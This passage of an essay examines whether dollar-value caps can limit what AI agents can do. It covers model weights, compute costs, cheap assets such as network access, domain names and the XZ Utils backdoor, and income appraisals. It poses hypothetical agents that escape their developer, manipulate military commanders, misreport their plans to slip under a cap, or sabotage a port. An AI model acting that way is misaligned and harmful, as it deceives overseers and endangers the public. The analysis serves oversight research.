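Alice has something similar in its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Xu and Shulman estimate that these would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to a rival company, Beta. They assume that a monopoly on Alice's abilities is worth one to three times the $1 trillion training cost, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta wins 10% to 50% of the market. The low figure follows from these assumptions, since $1 trillion × ½ × 10% is $50 billion. The high figure seems to leave out the halving. Including it gives $3 trillion × ½ × 50%, or $750 billion, which is still enormous for an AI with hardly any money.

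The argument shows that an overseer might forget to count the weights. It doesn't show that exchange value is the wrong measure, because the estimate measures what a buyer would pay. An overseer who remembered the weights might still record them at zero, because Alice can't lawfully sell weights that belong to Alpha.

Copying makes the price even less informative. Alice could sell its weights and still keep a copy. Ben Pace, another commenter, doubted that competition would only halve the profits, since two sellers can keep undercutting each other. Xu replied that the effect was unclear in practice, but that in theory perfect competition drives the price of software down to the very low cost of copying it. If many companies obtained Alice's weights, the price might fall to almost nothing, even though each copy would be as capable as before.

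Donald Hobson replied to Xu and Shulman that nobody should assume "resources" are a well-defined quantity. Hobson objected to the assumption that an agent can add to its resources only slowly, by reinvesting, and can survive sabotage by agents that have far less. A company may nominally control money or equipment that somebody else steals or redirects. In one of Hobson's examples, an AI with no nuclear weapons sends military commanders a carefully written message that gets them to aim their nuclear weapons where the AI wants.

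Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, three conquerors from one small region and one generation who overcame far larger forces. Kokotajlo thinks three cases are too many to explain by luck, and would list each side's particular advantages rather than compare totals. For example, Alpha's own copy of Alice might quietly work against Alpha, and the escaped copy would be free of Alpha's legal and ethical restrictions.

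The history is suggestive, but it also fits the view that the conquerors had assets an outsider would not have listed. Cortés had thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic helped him. A more complete list would have narrowed the apparent gap, but the epidemic's value would have been hard to quantify in advance. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that there is no agreed single scale for measuring an AI's capability to cause consequential effects.

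A cap needs a total that is reliably high when an agent could do serious damage, which is a weaker requirement than predicting who would win a war. Hobson's example is a problem even for this weaker requirement, because the AI needs only the skill to write the message and a way to send it.

### What a dollar of compute does

Of all assets, compute has the price closest to its usefulness on any given day, but the two can diverge quickly over time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for $0.0004 a question, so a dollar bought about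 2,500 answers instead of three.

A dollar cap counts every dollar the same, even as the price of running models falls. If an agent could spend its whole $50,000 limit on running models, the overseer would have to lower the limit to about $3,800 after one year and about $300 after two to keep the number of test answers the agent could buy constant.

Cheaper hardware explains only a little of this. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given amount of chip throughput falls by about 30% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much each year. Most of the rest presumably comes from better models, more efficient software and competition between providers. In one comparison from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a model needed about 43 million tokens (short pieces of text) to answer 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025.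 By December a newer model needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

An overseer who counted computing operations instead of dollars would also miss some of the change. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

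Rents can even move in the opposite direction from the cost of getting work done. The hourly rent of an H100 rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which mentions tighter credit as a possible cause. At the rates 정 gives, 10,000 H100 hours would have been worth $26,900 in early August 2026 and $32,800 a month later. An agent holding those hours would have gone over a $30,000 cap without acquiring anything.

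The 13-fold figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye warn against treating their own numbers as exact. They find that the decline slows as a given level of performance gets older, from about 75-fold a year at first to about fivefold two years later.

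Two comments on the article raise further doubts. Nils Lehr suggests that prices fall partly because AI companies sell at a loss. That matters for forecasts, but a subsidised answer is just as useful to the agent that buys it. Mira's comment is more relevant to power. She notes that finished work also needs retries, checks and often a person's approval, so its cost probably falls much more slowly than the cost of answering a test question.

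Whether an overseer should lower the cap also depends on what the cap is for. When compute becomes more productive for everyone, one agent's share of the world's computing power may not change, so a fixed dollar limit could still work reasonably well to stop that agent from outcompeting others. It works less well to limit damage that doesn't depend on what others have, such as false invoices, because the agent could write more of them in a day.

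An agent can also quickly get more out of the same budget by switching models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares models that anyone can download with closed models, which are available only through their makers. The cheapest downloadable model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed one costs. An agent that switched could do about five times as many of those tasks with its cash, but the cash would count the same toward its cap.

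## Cheap assets that gave their holders large effects

A few hundred dollars' worth of computation can be enough for an AI model to break into a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, reports that two OpenAI models did this without human help. The median cost for the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was $168.

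### A $168 break-in

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers measure hacking ability. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for models to find. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre review the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

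| Model | Successes in completed attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Several conditions made the task easier. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would.

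Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be unlikely (less than a 5% chance) if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But all twelve attempts were on one network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

The $168 paid only for computation, which anyone can buy. Breaking in also required a scarce asset, permission to use a particular model in a particular form, which has no ordinary sale price. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July 2026, failed every time, although the institute notes that more time or different prompting might have helped it. Someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have run into the safeguards that the testers had switched off. OpenAI offers a version that refuses fewer hacking requests, but only to approved security users, whom it monitors.

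The cyber ability of leading AI models may not stay scarce for long. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that this couldn't be used to predict whether downloadable models would match the latest jumps in ability.

The $168 also didn't buy a lasting asset, because the computation was gone once a run ended. If an appraiser valued the agent's new network access at zero, like the supplier login, the agent's total would have fallen by $168. An overseer who compared the totals before and after the break-in would conclude that the agent had become slightly weaker.

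### What criminals pay to get into a network

Criminals called initial access brokers sell footholds similar to the one the models got by accident. They break into company networks and sell the access, often to ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment to release them. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives prices from the security firm ZeroFox. Basic access cost about $1,427 on average in early 2023 and under $500 by the third quarter of 2026. Domain administrator credentials, which control a company's Windows network, averaged about $8,000.

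Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives a far higher figure, also widely repeated, of $113,275 for the average asking price on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. Very high prices on one forum, DarkForums, pulled up this average. On another, RAMP, the average was almost $6,400. A year earlier, Rapid7 had covered only three forums, where the average was just over $2,700 and 39% of sales fell between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* concludes that typical access still sells for hundreds to a few thousand dollars. All these figures are uncertain because brokers have been moving sales into private channels that outsiders can't easily watch.

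The losses from a ransomware attack can be hundreds of times larger than the price of the network access used to carry it out. CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison* reports that Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker, worked with ransomware gangs between July 2021 and November 2022. He charged up to $1,000 for access to a network, plus a percentage of the profits, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Help Net Security's *Russian initial access broker helped ransomware gangs extort millions* (2026) puts the actual losses at over $9 million.

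ITPro mentions at least eight confirmed victims. Access to their networks would have cost no more than $8,000 up front, or about $1 for every $1,100 lost. But it also mentions dozens of attacks, and if Volkov sold access to 50 networks, the ratio would be closer to $1 for every $180 lost.

These ratios make the access look cheaper than it was because they leave out Volkov's share of the profits, which could easily have been larger than the fee. The victims' losses also weren't all gains to the gangs. Two victims paid about $1.5 million between them, so most of the $9 million in losses presumably came from disrupted business and repairs. The price of access doesn't include those costs.

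One convicted broker may also not be typical of the trade. The best figures for the whole trade come from Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments. It estimated ransom payments in 2025 at $820 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That is roughly $59 in ransom for each dollar that brokers received.

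BeInCrypto quotes two warnings from Chainalysis about comparing these sums. Brokers also sell to each other and to criminals who don't use ransomware, which makes the ratio too low, and some gangs get into networks without a broker, which makes it too high. The second problem could be larger, because ZeroFox counted 2,381 claimed ransomware and extortion incidents in the third quarter of 2026, but only about 370 public listings for network access per quarter at the start of the year. Private sales may account for some of the difference.

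To turn access to a company's network into a ransom, a gang also needs malware, people who can use it and a way to launder the money. The access may be worth nothing to a buyer who lacks these. Even a gang that has them risks prison, and most victims don't pay. Chainalysis put the payment rate at 28.8% in 2025.

An AI agent that works in a company's IT department may lawfully hold the same kind of administrator credentials that criminals sell for $8,000. A valuer who counts only lawful sales would value them at zero. Criminal prices would be a better measure, since criminals pay more for more powerful access. But an agent could hold credentials for six companies, valued at $8,000 each, and stay under a $50,000 cap.

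### A lapsed domain name for $20

In September 2024 the security firm watchTowr described what its researchers had been able to do with a domain name that cost about $20. The name, dotmobiregistry.net, had been the address of the official directory for websites ending in .mobi. The directory had moved, and the registration of the old address had lapsed in December 2023, but many computers around the world still had that address in their settings.

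Within days of the researchers setting up their own server there, more than 135,000 systems had contacted it, including government and military mail servers. Some companies that issue security certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine, also relied on the old address to find out who controlled a .mobi site. The researchers concluded that they could have obtained certificates for sites they didn't own and impersonated those sites, but they stopped before doing so.

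Anyone with $20 could have bought the domain name in the months when nobody owned it. Registrars charge about the same for most unclaimed names, so the price didn't depend on who was still contacting this one. Using that traffic took skill, and a buyer who wanted the name for a blog would probably never have noticed it.

The name's usefulness depended on other people's mistakes, so it could disappear without the holder doing anything. Once administrators corrected their settings, the name would be about as useful as any other. The certificate industry later voted to stop relying on such directories. An appraisal of what the name enabled would have been accurate for a few months at most. watchTowr's work also doesn't show how much damage a criminal would have done, since the researchers never tried to use a false certificate against anyone.

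### Trust that nobody could buy

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was a trusted co-maintainer who could publish new versions.

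In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on many of the computers that installed that version. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

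Jia Tan's position had no sale price because it rested on Collin's trust in one contributor, but it was expensive to get. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spent half their time for two years earning that trust (these numbers are invented), the position cost $150,000. Its replacement cost would have been a much better warning of its importance than its market price. Replacement cost might not work as a warning for AI agents, because an agent that writes good code cheaply could earn the trust of many projects at once, at very little cost for each.

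Other people could hardly have used Jia Tan's position without taking over the account, and the backdoor was useless without the key. But Collin had held the same power to publish new versions for far longer and used it to maintain the program, while Jia Tan used it to plant the backdoor. An appraiser who measured enabled capability would have valued both positions about equally.

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and no victims have come to light. The backdoor might have given its owner access to a huge number of computers, or somebody else might have found it a month later. The case is good evidence that a position of trust can let its holder do a great deal, but it doesn't show how often such a plan would succeed.

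### One percent of the votes

Shares are among the easiest assets to price, yet a small holding can give its holder as much influence as a large one. Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes in a company, and a proposal needs 51% to pass. The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures each shareholder's voting power by counting how often they are critical, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without them.

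| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99% | A and B |
| A and C | 51% | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100% | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C are critical once each. Dividing by the total of five gives A 3/5 of the voting power and B and C 1/5 each. C has as much voting power as B because either can complete a majority with A, while B and C together have only 50% of the votes. If the company is worth $100 million and every share sells at the same price, a cap based on exchange value would count B's holding as $49 million and C's as $1 million.

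What the 1% enables also depends on who buys it:

- If A buys it, A can pass any proposal alone.
- If B buys it, A and B have 50% each, and B can block any proposal.
- If an outsider buys it, the outsider can't pass or block anything without help.

The index partly captures this. Buying the 1% raises A's share from 3/5 to 1, B's from 1/5 to 1/2 and an outsider's from 0 to 1/5, so A gains the most. In another version of the index, a voter's power is the probability of being critical if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. That version gives A 3/4 and B and C 1/4 each, and the 1% adds exactly 1/4 to the power of whoever buys it. Both versions give B and C equal power, but only the first makes the 1% worth more to A than to anyone else.

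Price might also track power more closely in practice than the example suggests. Investors often pay extra for control of a company, and if C understood its position, it could ask A for far more than $1 million. Another weakness is that the index treats every coalition as equally likely. C's votes decide whether A gets its way if A and B never vote together, but they never matter if A and B always agree.

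The example is hypothetical, but Banzhaf was criticizing a real voting system. On the county board of Nassau County, New York, the members at one time had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass it. One of them together with all three of the smallest had at most 14 votes, so the member with 3 votes could never change the outcome.

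### An expensive asset that does very little

An asset's price can also overstate what its holder can do with it. In March 2021 the entrepreneur Sina Estavi paid about $2.9 million for a digital token representing the first tweet by Jack Dorsey, one of Twitter's founders. Anyone can read the tweet for free, and owning the token doesn't let the holder change the tweet or charge people to see it. Apart from the prestige, Estavi could do little with the token except sell it.

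An AI agent could hold such a token as easily as a person could. At its purchase price of $2.9 million, the token would be worth 58 times a $50,000 cap. Counting it at that price is reasonable as long as somebody will pay that much. But when Estavi offered it for about $48 million in April 2022, the best bid at the end of the auction was under $300, according to news reports at the time. An overseer who still counted the token at $2.9 million would have been restricting an agent that could do almost nothing with it.

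The problem is partly the use of the purchase price, since a careful valuer might never have accepted $2.9 million as the token's market value. The example is more convincing as a warning about assets with few buyers than as an objection to market prices in general. Gold also lets its holder do little except resell it, but it has many buyers, so counting it at its market price makes sense.

### What a handful of chosen cases can support

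Most of these cases became public because something unusual happened. Domain names lapse all the time, and journalists rarely report on one that gets no traffic. Prosecutors are more likely to pursue a broker whose customers did serious damage. An overseer therefore can't use these cases to estimate what fraction of cheap assets enable large effects, or how closely price matches what an asset lets its holder do across everything an agent might hold. To estimate that, a researcher would have to choose a sample of assets before knowing what effects they enable, and then find the price and effect of each.

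The selection can also have the opposite effect, because an attack like the one on XZ Utils can't be used as an example if nobody noticed it.

The AI Security Institute's result is less open to this worry than the others, because the designers didn't pick the Zero Energy network after seeing a model break into it. They meant it to be hard, and the institute's chief executive said the institute had expected it to withstand attacks for much longer. However, the result covers only one network, which nobody was defending.

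A few cases can be enough to refute a claim that allows no exceptions, such as the claim that an agent whose assets would sell for less than $50,000 can't do serious damage. The sales of network access are the strongest counterexample because the victims lost millions, though the gangs had other assets too. The other cases are weaker counterexamples because the institute's company was simulated, the researchers at watchTowr held back, and Freund found the backdoor in time.

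Whether rare exceptions matter for a cap depends partly on how an agent comes to hold its assets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3 in every 10,000 lapsed domain names would give their buyer some dangerous power. A name picked at random would almost certainly be harmless. But an agent with $50,000 could buy 2,500 names at $20 each, and the chance that at least one of them is dangerous would be:

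1 − (1 − 0.0003)^2,500 ≈ 53%

An agent that looked for dangerous domain names would need far fewer. An agent with no interest in them would probably never own one, so the evidence from domain names should worry an overseer mainly if agents might look for them. Administrator credentials are a more ordinary problem, because companies give them to agents to do their jobs.

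## Why an income appraisal depends on the agent's own plans

If an asset's sale price can miss most of what an agent could do with it, an overseer might instead value the asset by what it will earn for the agent. The income method forecasts the money an asset will bring in and discounts it to present value. It can produce a figure for things nobody sells, such as a login, and include the value an agent gets from a skill that no buyer has. But someone has to forecast the earnings, which usually depend on what the holder decides to do with the asset.

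### Discounting a forecast

Most income valuations are versions of one technique, discounted cash flow. The IVSC breaks it into six steps:

1. Choose the type of cash flow, such as before or after tax.
2. Choose how many years to forecast.
3. Forecast the money coming in and going out each year, counting costs saved as well as income.
4. Decide whether the asset will still be worth something after the last forecast year, and if so, how much (the terminal value).
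5. Choose a discount rate that reflects both the delay and the risk that the money won't arrive.
6. Discount each amount to today and add them up.

If *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the net amounts for each year, *T* is the terminal value, *r* is the discount rate and *n* is the number of years, the value is:

*V* = *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + (*C*ₙ + *T*)/(1 + *r*)ⁿ

Suppose an agent wants a dataset of ship arrivals that will be useful for five years and worthless afterwards. It could use the data to time its owner's orders, which would save $300 a year. Or it could sell delay forecasts to freight companies, which would earn $40,000 a year after costs. The discount rate is 10%.

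| Year | Today's value of $1 | Timing orders | Selling forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.909 | $273 | $36,364 |
| 2 | $0.826 | $248 | $33,058 |
| 3 | $0.751 | $225 | $30,053 |
| 4 | $0.683 | $205 | $27,321 |
| 5 | $0.621 | $186 | $24,837 |
| **Total** | | **about $1,140** | **about $151,600** |

Under a $50,000 cap, an agent with no other assets could easily hold the dataset on the first plan, but on the second it would exceed the cap three times over. The appraisal reaches the cap when the agent plans to earn about $13,190 a year from the dataset.

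The discount rate matters much less than the plan. Raising it from 5% to 20% lowers the first total from about $1,300 to $900 and the second from about $173,200 to $119,600, so the agent passes or fails as before. Unfortunately, the plan is also harder for outsiders to check. According to the IASB, its predecessor required companies to base the discount rate on the market because nobody could objectively verify a company's own rate. It still let companies forecast their own cash flows.

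### Whose forecast the appraiser uses

An income appraisal can rely on the holder's plans, but not every one does. Under the IVSC's standards, a forecast for market value should be one that market participants would make, while a forecast for investment value may reflect the reasonable expectations of one particular investor. Under the same standards, how long one investor intends to keep an asset shouldn't affect its value, except that a valuer estimating investment value may consider it when choosing the forecast period.

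The argument that an appraisal must rely on the agent's plans needs three premises:

1. The asset's income depends on how its holder uses it.
2. The holder whose use matters is the agent, not a typical buyer.
3. The appraiser can learn how the agent will use the asset only from the agent.

A government bond pays the same interest to anyone, but the income from data usually depends on who holds it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that a dataset's value varies with the buyer's other holdings, the application and the datasets it is combined with.

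Whether the second premise holds depends on which value the overseer wants. Suppose ten firms already sell delay forecasts and each earns about $40,000 a year from a dataset like this one. An appraiser estimating market value could use $40,000 whatever the agent planned to do, even if the agent promised to use the data only to time its owner's orders. That figure would be a fair guide to what the agent could earn.

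If nobody else can make such forecasts, the market value will leave out the income from them. An overseer who wants to count that income has to forecast what this agent will do. A market valuation may even rely on the owner's forecast. The IASB's predecessor thought that a company's own value in use would be a reasonable estimate of fair value when an asset had no deep and liquid market, as it expected for most intangible assets.

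The third premise is false as it stands, because an appraiser needn't accept the agent's word. The IVSC requires appraisers to analyse any forecast, whoever supplied it, and they could predict the agent's behaviour from its records or from tests. But that is still a prediction about the agent's plans, and the right planned-use value would change if those plans did, even if the appraiser never asked about them.

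So the original claim holds when the overseer wants to know the asset's value to the holder, or when no other party has a comparable use for the asset and the overseer still wants to count the holder's use.

### How much of the income comes from the asset

Knowing the agent's plan still isn't enough to value the dataset, because the dataset earns nothing without the agent's skill and some processor time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the attribution problem, since data produces income together with algorithms, engineers and a brand. It lists two more difficulties for the income method. Data has some future uses that nobody has thought of yet, and there is no standard schedule for how quickly data loses value.

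In an article for the IMF (2025), the economist Laura Veldkamp writes that the usual way to measure how much data adds to a firm's profits is to estimate what the profits would have been without it. This requires modeling a situation that never happened. Veldkamp considers this feasible in finance, where economists know how investors use data.

Under a cap, the comparison gives the agent a second figure to argue about. Suppose it admits it will earn $40,000 a year from delay forecasts, but says it could earn $28,000 from cruder forecasts based on public weather reports. The dataset then adds only $12,000 a year, which is worth about $45,500 over five years, and the agent passes. To check the $28,000 figure, the appraiser would have to work out how well the agent could do with data it has no current plan to use.

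### Plans that are false or that change

An agent that wants the dataset has a reason to falsely declare the $300 plan, because doing so would lower the recorded value by about $150,000. The overseer can remove that reason only by making honesty the better option for the agent.

An honest agent can cause the same error by changing its mind, since a user might give it a new instruction or it might notice a use it had missed. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that economists have too little evidence about how AI systems behave to treat them simply as people. It cites research that challenges whether language models have stable preferences, and notes that few researchers have studied whether the models' beliefs are well calibrated. Unstable preferences would make an agent's plan today a poor guide to its plan next year, and badly calibrated beliefs would make even a sincere forecast unreliable.

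Audits partly help with this, because an auditor with access to the agent's accounts and logs can find out whether it sold forecasts last year. But if the agent switches plans the day after an annual review, it can hold an asset worth three times its cap for a year before anyone notices. Continuous monitoring might catch the first sale within hours if the agent uses accounts that the overseer can see. That should be enough for a business that grows slowly, but it would be little use against a plan that the agent can finish in one step.

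Past results are weaker evidence for a forecast than they look. The IVSC suggests comparing a forecast with the asset's past performance, similar assets, and how earlier forecasts turned out. The IASB once proposed requiring companies' forecasts to take account of how accurate management's earlier forecasts had been. Many respondents objected, partly because an old record may be irrelevant after a major change of management. The board dropped the requirement and instead told managers to examine why past forecasts were wrong and to keep their assumptions consistent with past results where circumstances allowed.

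Replacing an agent's underlying model is a similar change, and it can happen several times a year. An appraiser who extrapolated from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network would have badly underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if the model stays the same, past income reflects only what the agent chose to do. For example, an agent that has spent three years timing orders may also have been able to sell forecasts.

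Outside estimates of income avoid the agent's influence. The appraiser could ask freight companies what delay forecasts are worth to them, or commission an estimate from another forecasting firm. These estimates will be most accurate when other parties could use the dataset in much the same way as the agent can, which is also when a market valuation would have worked.

Unlike companies, AI agents can be compared with copies of themselves, since many copies of the same model may be working at once. If a dozen copies with similar tools make money from ship data, a thirteenth probably could too. The comparison is imperfect because the copies may have different tools or customers, but it gives evidence of what the agent *could* do that doesn't depend on what this particular copy intends.

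### The limits that accountants put on forecasts

Companies face a milder version of the same problem when they estimate value in use for their accounts. Australia's accounting board, the AASB (2026), publishes the international standard, IAS 36, under its own number, and the text it registered in March 2026 shows the rules now in force. A company starts from the latest budgets that its management has approved. It must then satisfy several conditions:

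- The assumptions must be reasonable and supportable, with greater weight on external evidence.
- The budgets may cover at most five years, unless the company can justify a longer period.
- Growth after that must be steady or declining, and no faster than the long-term average for the industry, country or market, unless the company can justify a higher rate.
- The forecast must leave out improvements and uncommitted restructuring.

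Nearly all these conditions guard against forecasts that are too high. Grant Thornton's *Insights into IAS 36*, an accounting firm's guide, points out that a budget is a management tool and may contain targets meant to stretch the staff. Some companies prepare both an aggressive budget and a realistic one, and the guide recommends using the realistic one to calculate value in use.

An agent under a cap gains from a forecast that is too low, so most of these conditions would do little to protect the overseer. A plan to save $300 a year by timing orders is reasonable and supportable, but it leaves out the other thing the agent could do. If the agent had two plans, the overseer would probably learn more from the more aggressive one.

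The exclusion of uncommitted changes may not last. In April, the IASB (2026) tentatively decided, with nine of its 13 members in favour, to go ahead with a proposal to remove it, and to add no new safeguards. The project was still open in late November, and its web page, the IASB's *Goodwill and Impairment* (2026), lists a decision on the project's direction as the next milestone, so the exclusion still applies.

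The reasons for the change are mostly practical. The IASB's staff paper *Restructuring and enhancement cash flows* (2026) explains that companies find it hard to separate spending that maintains an asset from spending that improves it. Removing the exclusion would let companies use their own budgets with fewer adjustments. Many respondents disagreed, and many of them feared managers would become more over-optimistic. A later IASB staff paper, *Whether to retain other proposals* (2026), replies that requiring reasonable and supportable assumptions is enough protection.

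Under the proposed wording, a forecast would include income from an asset's "current potential" to be restructured, improved or enhanced, which sounds close to enabled capability. But the income would count only if it also met the existing rules on forecasts, including the rule that they start from approved budgets. If an agent's budget doesn't include selling delay forecasts, the dataset's potential for that use would add nothing to the appraisal.

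The IASB staff tested an example with several advisory groups. In it, a company plans to turn an unused warehouse at its factory into extra production space. It owns the warehouse, holds the necessary permits and has found the plan financially feasible, so it includes the expected income. It is also considering buying the land next door, but it doesn't own that land, has no permits for it and hasn't finished assessing whether the plan is financially feasible. One adviser argued that a company with good information and a real intention to proceed should be able to count a project's income before it has the permits. The staff recommended leaving any example out of the standard, and the board tentatively agreed.

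### When permission depends on the value

Under a cap, permission to hold an asset depends on the asset's value, which can in turn depend on the permission. A factory's permits don't create this circularity, because the office that grants them doesn't base its decision on the value in the company's accounts.

Suppose the overseer must let an agent hold the ship dataset if the dataset's planned-use value is $50,000 or less, and must refuse otherwise. The appraiser counts only plans that the agent will be able to carry out. The agent has no other assets, and it would sell forecasts if it could.

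| Ruling | What the agent can plan | Value | Ruling that the cap requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Selling forecasts | $151,600 | Refuse |
| Refuse | Nothing that uses the dataset | $0 | Allow |

Neither ruling is consistent with the rule. If *L* is the limit, the contradiction appears whenever:

*V*(refuse) ≤ *L* < *V*(allow)

The contradiction affects only assets that would take the agent over its limit, which are the ones a cap is supposed to keep out. Assets that are worth little to the agent even when it has them don't cause this problem. An overseer who reviewed the dataset every January, valuing it by what the agent could plan at the time, would take it away one year and give it back the next.

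With two assets, the rule may allow more than one consistent decision. Suppose the agent needs both the dataset and a block of processor time to sell forecasts, and each is worth only a few thousand dollars to it without the other. The overseer can consistently allow the dataset and refuse the processor time, or do the reverse. The dataset's value then depends on which application the overseer considers first.

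An overseer can remove the contradiction by always valuing an asset as if the agent held it and could use it freely. The dataset is then worth $151,600 even after the overseer refuses it. Buyers do the same when they estimate what a building would be worth to them if they owned it. The appraiser has to assume free use because an agent that held the dataset but obeyed the cap couldn't sell forecasts, and the value would fall again.

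This repair also deals with the order of applications if the appraiser values the dataset and the processor time together, as if the agent held both.

An income appraisal requires the appraiser to know what the agent would do with something it doesn't have. An agent that expects a refusal may never have made a plan. The appraiser could ask for a hypothetical one, but the agent could lie without penalty. The appraiser could instead assume the highest-earning use the agent could manage, which requires a model of what the agent can do, including its skills, its other assets and the costs it would face. The agent's actual plan would then no longer affect the figure, so the result would not be planned-use value. It would be closer to enabled capability, limited to uses that make money.

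The repaired rule is stricter and will sometimes be unfair. An agent that honestly wants to save its owner $300 a year can't have the dataset because it could use the data for something far more lucrative. The overseer might avoid this by changing the asset. For example, a separate program could hold the data and answer only questions about the owner's own orders. Free use of this service is worth about $1,140, so the agent may have it. This works only if the agent can't get round the program's restrictions, which the overseer can test without knowing what the agent intends.

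### Goals that bring in no money

All of this assumes that the agent wants the dataset to make or save money. Suppose instead that it wants to shut down a port. It uses the arrival times to send false safety complaints when they will delay the most ships, and it spends $5,000 a year doing so. The plan earns nothing, so a discounted cash flow valuation gives the dataset a value of about −$19,000. If the overseer adds this to the value of the agent's other assets, the agent gains about $19,000 of room under its cap.

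Setting a minimum value of zero wouldn't fix the appraisal, because zero isn't a sensible measure of the power to disrupt a port either. Changing the discount rate won't help. An honest declaration won't help either, since the agent could truthfully describe its whole plan and the income would still be nil.

Many goals that aren't about money still involve it. If Arbel and colleagues are right that promoting any goal takes resources, an agent that wants to close a port may first want to earn money. An income appraisal can count the assets that help the agent earn, but it leaves out those that matter when the agent stops accumulating money and starts spending it.

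When an asset doesn't directly earn income and is too unusual for the other methods, the IVSC has valuers use cost. If the dataset would cost $2,000 to recreate, they would record roughly $2,000, whether the agent meant to use it to time orders or to delay ships. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes cost as the easiest measure of data to compute and the least informative, because it measures what went into the dataset. It argues that a dataset that cost 500 million rupees but that nobody uses hasn't created 500 million rupees of value. For a cap, the bigger worry is that a dataset that cost almost nothing may have large effects.

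The amount the agent would pay for the asset can reflect any kind of goal, but it also depends on how much money the agent has. Averaging over many possible goals might avoid that dependence, and it would remove the need to know the agent's own goals.

### Proposals to value agents by what they produce

A few researchers have begun to apply income methods to AI agents. Sun, Tang and Wang, in *AI Fundamentals*, propose a measure called agent Economic Value, intended to be compatible with ordinary American accounting rules. It would price an agent's work and the data traces from which agents learn. They extend it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, by treating rewards grounded in real outcomes as cash flows.

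By treating rewards as cash flows, an appraiser could value assets that serve some goals that earn no money. If an agent's trainers rewarded it for reducing hospital waiting times, a dataset that helped it reduce them would have a positive value. But this works only for goals that somebody has written down as a reward, and an overseer wants a cap partly because the agent may have picked up other goals. The appraiser would also need an exchange rate between rewards and dollars to add the dataset's value to that of other assets.

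*Agentomics* (Zhu, 2026) values human and artificial agents by what they contribute to a workflow, a set of tasks they carry out together. The framework includes the value the workflow produces, the cost of running it, its reliability and the expected losses when it fails. Including losses improves on counting income alone. But a business would naturally measure the losses in its own workflow, while an overseer also has to consider harm to people outside it.

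Both proposals seem better suited to a company working out what an agent is worth to it than to an overseer deciding what a new asset would let the agent do, because an agent worth very little to its employer can still hold the login to a hospital's medicine supply.

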